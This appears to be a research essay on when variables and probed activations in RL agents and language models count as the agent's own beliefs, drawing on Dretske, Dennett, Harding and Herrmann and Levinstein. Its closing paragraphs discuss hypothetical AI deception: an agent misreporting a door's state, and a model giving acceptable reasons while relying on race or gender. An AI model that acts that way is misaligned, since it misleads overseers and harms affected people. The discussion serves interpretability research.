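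Of the 682 times the model changed its preferred action, only 14 (2.1%) came with a change in whether any of its six answers to the questions was correct. If the model had changed its preferred action because it had corrected a mistake about the grid, its answers should have changed at the same time. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct.

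This is good evidence that these six beliefs don't drive most of the changes. But the six questions covered only the four neighboring cells, the key and the door. A model that recalculates the route to the key could have a good reason to change its move without changing any of those answers. Its confidence in an answer could also rise or fall without the answer changing from wrong to right. The answers did help Okcu and colleagues predict which good choices would soon turn bad. Adding them raised the prediction score from 0.273 to 0.334, compared with 0.066 for random ranking.

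### Editing the text and editing the activations

The last experiments changed the model's reasoning to test whether its action would change too. When the researchers gave the model one situation together with the beginning of its reasoning about another, it assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that belonged to the actual situation. The researchers also tried adding a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time when it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

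Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them over the last 12 tokens of reasoning, at a place in the network where they could decode how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended action, while replacing all of them produced it in 20.8% of cases.

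Okcu and colleagues caution that a probe shows that information can be decoded, which isn't direct access to what the model believes, and that the values are estimated from behavior. They tried only certain layers and editing methods, so the failed edits don't rule out that the model uses the information. The successful edits in Sokoban show that the outcome can be very different in another network.

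Another reason not to read these experiments as a test of beliefs is that neither intervention changed only a fact about the grid. The added sentence named a move, so its success shows that the model follows a recommendation in its own reasoning. The activation edits also targeted the choice of action. A closer test would insert "the door is already open" and check whether the agent heads for the door without the key.

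### What this means for a short list of names

A designer can give a policy one variable for the lock, but the rest of the network can still represent other things. The T-maze agents tracked their position, which they didn't need for choosing a direction, and random variables that were irrelevant to the task. The Sokoban agent had a plan. Adding an accurate variable for some named fact to either network would not have revealed any of this.

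Researchers can use probes to extend the list of named beliefs. In a policy like Oguntola and colleagues', they could train probes on the residual for information about the flood, the lamp or the caretaker's location, then edit whatever they find and check whether the agent's behavior changes as expected. A probe for information about the lock should receive both the belief variable and the residual, because the residual might only indicate errors in the displayed belief.

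But probes don't provide a complete inventory either, because each one tests only for something that someone has thought of and collected labels for. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts before they looked. Even the method of Richens and colleagues, which needs no access to the network, requires the experimenter to specify which states and transitions to ask about. *Machine Theory of Mind* acknowledges the same difficulty for reported beliefs, because nobody can train an output for every aspect of the world. An auditor who finds that the lock variable is accurate would still need a separate test to find out whether the agent also keeps track of the caretaker.

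## When does a variable count as the agent's own belief?

A designer can call a variable a belief, but the policy may still act on something else. Philosophers disagree about what would justify calling something a belief. Some look for a state inside the agent that has a certain function, while others look only at how the agent behaves. They can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same policy.

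### A state that carries information

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) holds that a signal carries the information that a door is locked only if it makes this certain. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry two pieces of information with a probability of 0.91 each, but not the information that both are true. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even if no single link loses it. And someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones doesn't know from the draw alone that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

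By this standard, a lock variable at 0.73 in the original door problem carries the information that the lamp is lit, but not that the door is locked.

For Dretske, a belief is an internal structure that has acquired, through learning, the job of carrying a certain kind of information. A belief is false when the structure fails at that job. Training gives a lock variable roughly this kind of history. But the lamp never makes the state of the lock certain, so it is hard to see how the variable could have learned to carry that information in the strict sense.

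Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when activations in a language model represent a property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular. Harding proposes three conditions: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. Mutual information is enough to test the first condition here. A lock variable based on the lamp carries 0.19 bits about the lock, out of the 1 bit needed to determine the lock's state. The researcher chooses the threshold for how much information is enough.

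### What makes a variable wrong

If a state represented whatever it correlates with, it could never be wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, gives the example of a "horse" unit that also responds to a cow seen at night. The unit correlates perfectly with "horse, or cow at night", so we need some standard beyond correlation to call its response to the cow a mistake.

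One answer is that a state represents what it has the function of representing. Dretske took this route in a later article, as Feser (2010) explains. The dialogue suggests that a network's training could supply the function. This suits belief variables unusually well, because their labels record what training optimized them to match. If a head confuses jammed doors with locked ones, its output is wrong because the label was "locked", not "locked or jammed". A unit that nobody trained on labels has no such record. (The general theory is disputed: Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation.)

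A mechanism's function may also depend on what people choose it to do. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes a vending machine's coin detector, built to accept American quarters. It also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight, which is an error in the United States. If a company in Panama chooses the detector because it accepts the local coin, accepting that coin becomes correct and accepting a quarter becomes an error, even though nothing inside the detector has changed.

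Likewise, someone could reuse the door agent in a building where the lamp shows whether a door has an alarm. The agent's "lock" variable might then work well as an alarm variable. Dennett thinks human beliefs depend on interpretation in the same way. Dretske and others deny this, but Dennett expects both sides to agree about artifacts.

### Harding's tests applied to the door

To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding would reduce that information, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether performance gets worse in a way that fits the property. To test whether the network misrepresents the property, she would move the information toward the truth and check whether performance improves. This is difficult in most networks because nobody knows how the later layers interpret the activations. Harding notes that it would be easier if the later layers took a probe's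 predictions as their input, which is essentially how a belief variable works.

Here are the average rewards for three policies from earlier sections, in the original door problem without the flood. Each policy takes its more probable action. An experimenter removes the information by setting the first two policies' variables to 0.5 and the third policy's yes-or-no display to a random value.

| Policy | Unchanged | Information removed | True state supplied |
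|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only its lock variable | 3.6 | 2 | 6 |
| Copies the lamp into its residual and ignores the variable | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Has a residual that flags errors in the display | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The first policy passes both tests and the second fails both. A readout that nothing uses, such as the reconstructed belief in Nguyen and colleagues' robots, would also fail both. Such a readout carries information and is wrong whenever it differs from its training target, but correcting it can't improve the agent's actions.

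The third policy passes the first test but fails the second, because its display is only half of a code. That is a reason to keep a test for misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like Harding's first two but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes the opposite view in a worked example, where a variable that misrepresents two different inputs as the same may partly explain a small network's wrong answer.

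Harding's tests are hard to apply when the agent is uncertain, though. Suppose the lamp is lit but the door is unlocked. Changing the first policy's variable from 0.73 to 0 raises its reward from 2 to 10, so 0.73 counts as a misrepresentation under the test, even though it was the correct posterior. If the experimenter treats the posterior as the truth, there is nothing to correct. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to decide whether to judge the belief against the actual state of the door or against the agent's evidence.

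The test for use can also miss a variable that matters if it covers only one decision. For example, with the lamp lit, changing the variable from 0.73 to 0.5 leaves the agent on the detour. Averaging over both lamp readings avoids this problem.

### Acting as if the door were locked

Another tradition identifies belief with a pattern of behavior. Believing that the door is locked means, roughly, being disposed to act as if it were, given one's aims. Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s is an early source for this approach and for the idea of inferring a person's degrees of belief from their preferences.

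Bets are the standard way of doing this, and the detour can serve as one. If the detour's reward is $d$, trying the door is better when the probability of "locked" is below $(10-d)/20$. An agent that takes the detour when its reward is −4 but tries the door when it is −5 is acting as if that probability is between 0.70 and 0.75. This works only if the agent can observe the detour's reward and has learned to respond to it. A policy trained only with a detour reward of 2 would take the detour in both cases, and its behavior would fit any probability above 0.4.

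Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a believer is anything whose behavior we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He calls this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. One objection is that even a lectern would qualify, since we could predict that it will stay put by supposing that it wants to. Dennett replies that we learn nothing new by supposing this.

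The simplest door policy is close to the lectern. The rule "it takes the detour when the lamp is lit" predicts everything it does, so mentioning a belief adds nothing. But if the agent can also hear the bolt, see the caretaker and remember earlier visits, "it thinks the door is probably locked" predicts the detour whichever way the evidence arrived, and replaces a long list of separate rules. Dennett makes a similar point about a thermostat. A simple one could just as well control the water level in a tank, so little ties its states to temperature. Each new way of sensing or changing the temperature narrows down what those states could be about.

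By this standard, the policy that copies the lamp can believe that the door is probably locked while ignoring its lock variable. The variable then correctly describes what the agent believes, but it isn't the reason the agent believes it. In the policy with the error-flagging residual, the variable can misdescribe the agent. When its display wrongly shows "locked", the agent opens the door, which indicates that it believes the door is unlocked.

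Behavior is ambiguous evidence of belief because it also depends on what the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a person who expects rain but takes no umbrella because they like getting wet. Similarly, an agent that always takes the detour might believe that every door is locked, or it might have learned to avoid doors. The training reward is a reasonable first guess at the agent's aims, but a policy doesn't necessarily pursue what its designers rewarded.

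### Four conditions for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, combine parts of both traditions. They look inside the model because language models have limited behavior and can't collect on a bet. A representation is more like a belief the better it meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
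- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability, and rewording a claim doesn't change it.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

No single condition is enough to make a variable count as the agent's own belief. In their earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had classified statements as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth only in the original data.

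They considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, but rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well. In a small simulator, the testing problem largely disappears because a program can calculate the posterior. The distinction matters when someone relocks a door out of the agent's sight, because a 0.10 probability that the door is locked is then inaccurate but entirely reasonable.

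Uniformity is easier to meet for belief variables than for probes, because a designer can give every variable the same scale from 0 to 1, and a single lock variable covers only one subject. Coherence is harder, because a policy usually has several variables.

### Beliefs that can't all be true

Suppose a door can't lock itself, and nobody can walk through it while it is locked. One variable gives a probability of 0.90 that the door is locked, and another gives 0.95 that the agent has just walked through it. These can't both be true, so the probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.85. Someone who treated them as fair prices for two tickets, each paying 1 if its claim is true, would pay 1.85 for both and get back at most 1, losing at least 0.85.

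Perfect training on the same input $x$ would prevent this. If $L$ means "locked" and $W$ means "just walked through", the ideal outputs satisfy

$$\Pr(L \mid x) + \Pr(W \mid x) = \Pr(L \text{ or } W \mid x) \le 1.$$

Real heads can break the rule because they are imperfect or because they receive different inputs. If the lock head receives only the lamp while the other head has a memory, the lock head may output 0.73 just after the agent comes through the door. Each head could be perfectly calibrated on its own input, so checking them one at a time wouldn't reveal the contradiction.

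Variables can also be consistent but leave out how facts are connected. For example, two buildings might each have two doors. In one, a single lock controls both doors. In the other, exactly one door is locked. Before the agent has any evidence, the correct probability that each door is locked is 0.5 in both buildings. If the first door turns out to be locked, the agent should give up on the second door in the building with the shared lock, but try it in the other. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition requires a representation to cover combinations such as "both doors are locked", and two separate variables don't.

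A full belief state, which gives a probability to every combination of facts, would solve both problems, but 20 yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar choice between theories that liken beliefs to maps and theories that liken them to sentences. Moving a mountain on a map automatically changes its distance from everything else, and a single map can't easily contradict itself. A list of sentences can easily contradict itself, because changing one sentence leaves the others as they were. The full belief state is like the map in this respect, and a set of separate variables is like the list.

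Some incoherence doesn't rule out belief, since people are incoherent too. Dennett starts by assuming that a believer holds no contradictory beliefs and relaxes this assumption where necessary. He thinks that in severe cases there may be no fact about which of two contradictory things a person believes.

A supervisor can also check coherence without knowing the truth. In a real building with no labels, a total of 1.85 shows that at least one variable is wrong. A total below 1 is much weaker evidence that the variables are right, because false beliefs can be consistent with each other.

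### Where the standards disagree

| Case | Carries information, is used and can be wrong | Agent acts as if it were true | Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout that nothing uses | Fails on use | Possible, if the policy responds to the same evidence | Fails on use |
| Variable that is the policy's only input | Passes if the policy responds to it as its name suggests | Usually | Can pass, if the variables are accurate and fit together |
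| Variable beside a residual | Depends on what the residual does | Possible even if the policy ignores the variable | Depends on what the residual does |
| Written belief with no other memory | Passes if the model acts on what the text states | Usually | Can express combinations, but may contradict itself |

The second case isn't guaranteed, because a policy can take the detour regardless of the value of its only input. It can also respond wrongly to a variable, as one policy did when it treated a slightly higher lock value as a sign of a guard.

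A written belief looks most like an ordinary belief because it can state that both doors are locked or that at least one is open. But Dennett warns against taking sentences as the model for all belief. Putting a conviction into words often makes it more definite than it was. For example, if a lit lamp means the door is locked with probability 0.73, an agent that sees the lamp and writes "the door is locked" presents that probability as certainty.

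### Is "belief" only a label?

A designer might reply that none of this matters, because "belief" is a convenient name for an estimate and transparency requires only that the estimate be readable and accurate. This position has respectable support among philosophers. Some consider beliefs real in the way the equator is real, as something useful to talk about even though there is no line on the ground. Dretske denied that bacteria steering by internal magnets have beliefs, but he thought the exact complexity a creature needs to have them was a question of terminology. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga argues that many simple detectors are genuine representations.

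A calibrated readout is useful to someone who only wants to know about the door, even if the policy ignores it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) raises the question of whether a thermometer represents the temperature in itself or only for the person who reads it, and the thermometer is equally useful in either case.

An accurate estimate of the lock isn't enough to predict the agent's next action. If the policy acts on a separate copy of the lamp signal in the residual, the readout predicts its choices only while the readout and that copy agree. Suppose glare makes the belief head miss a lit lamp but doesn't affect the residual. The readout falls to 0.22, so a supervisor expects the agent to try the door, but it takes the detour. If the glare affects only the residual, the readout stays at 0.73 and the supervisor expects a detour, but the agent walks up to the door.

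Correcting the agent through the variable, or using the variable to explain a past action, requires the policy to use it in the way its name suggests. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a language model that recommends job candidates and offers acceptable reasons while relying on race or gender. An accurate readout of each candidate's qualifications wouldn't reveal this.

Detecting deception depends most directly on whether the variable is the agent's own belief. Suppose an agent reports that a door is unlocked while its variable for "the door is locked" is at 0.95. If the agent uses that variable to make its other choices about the door, the mismatch is evidence that it is misreporting what it acts on. If nothing uses the variable, the head may have extracted something from the observation that the rest of the policy missed, and the report could be an honest mistake.
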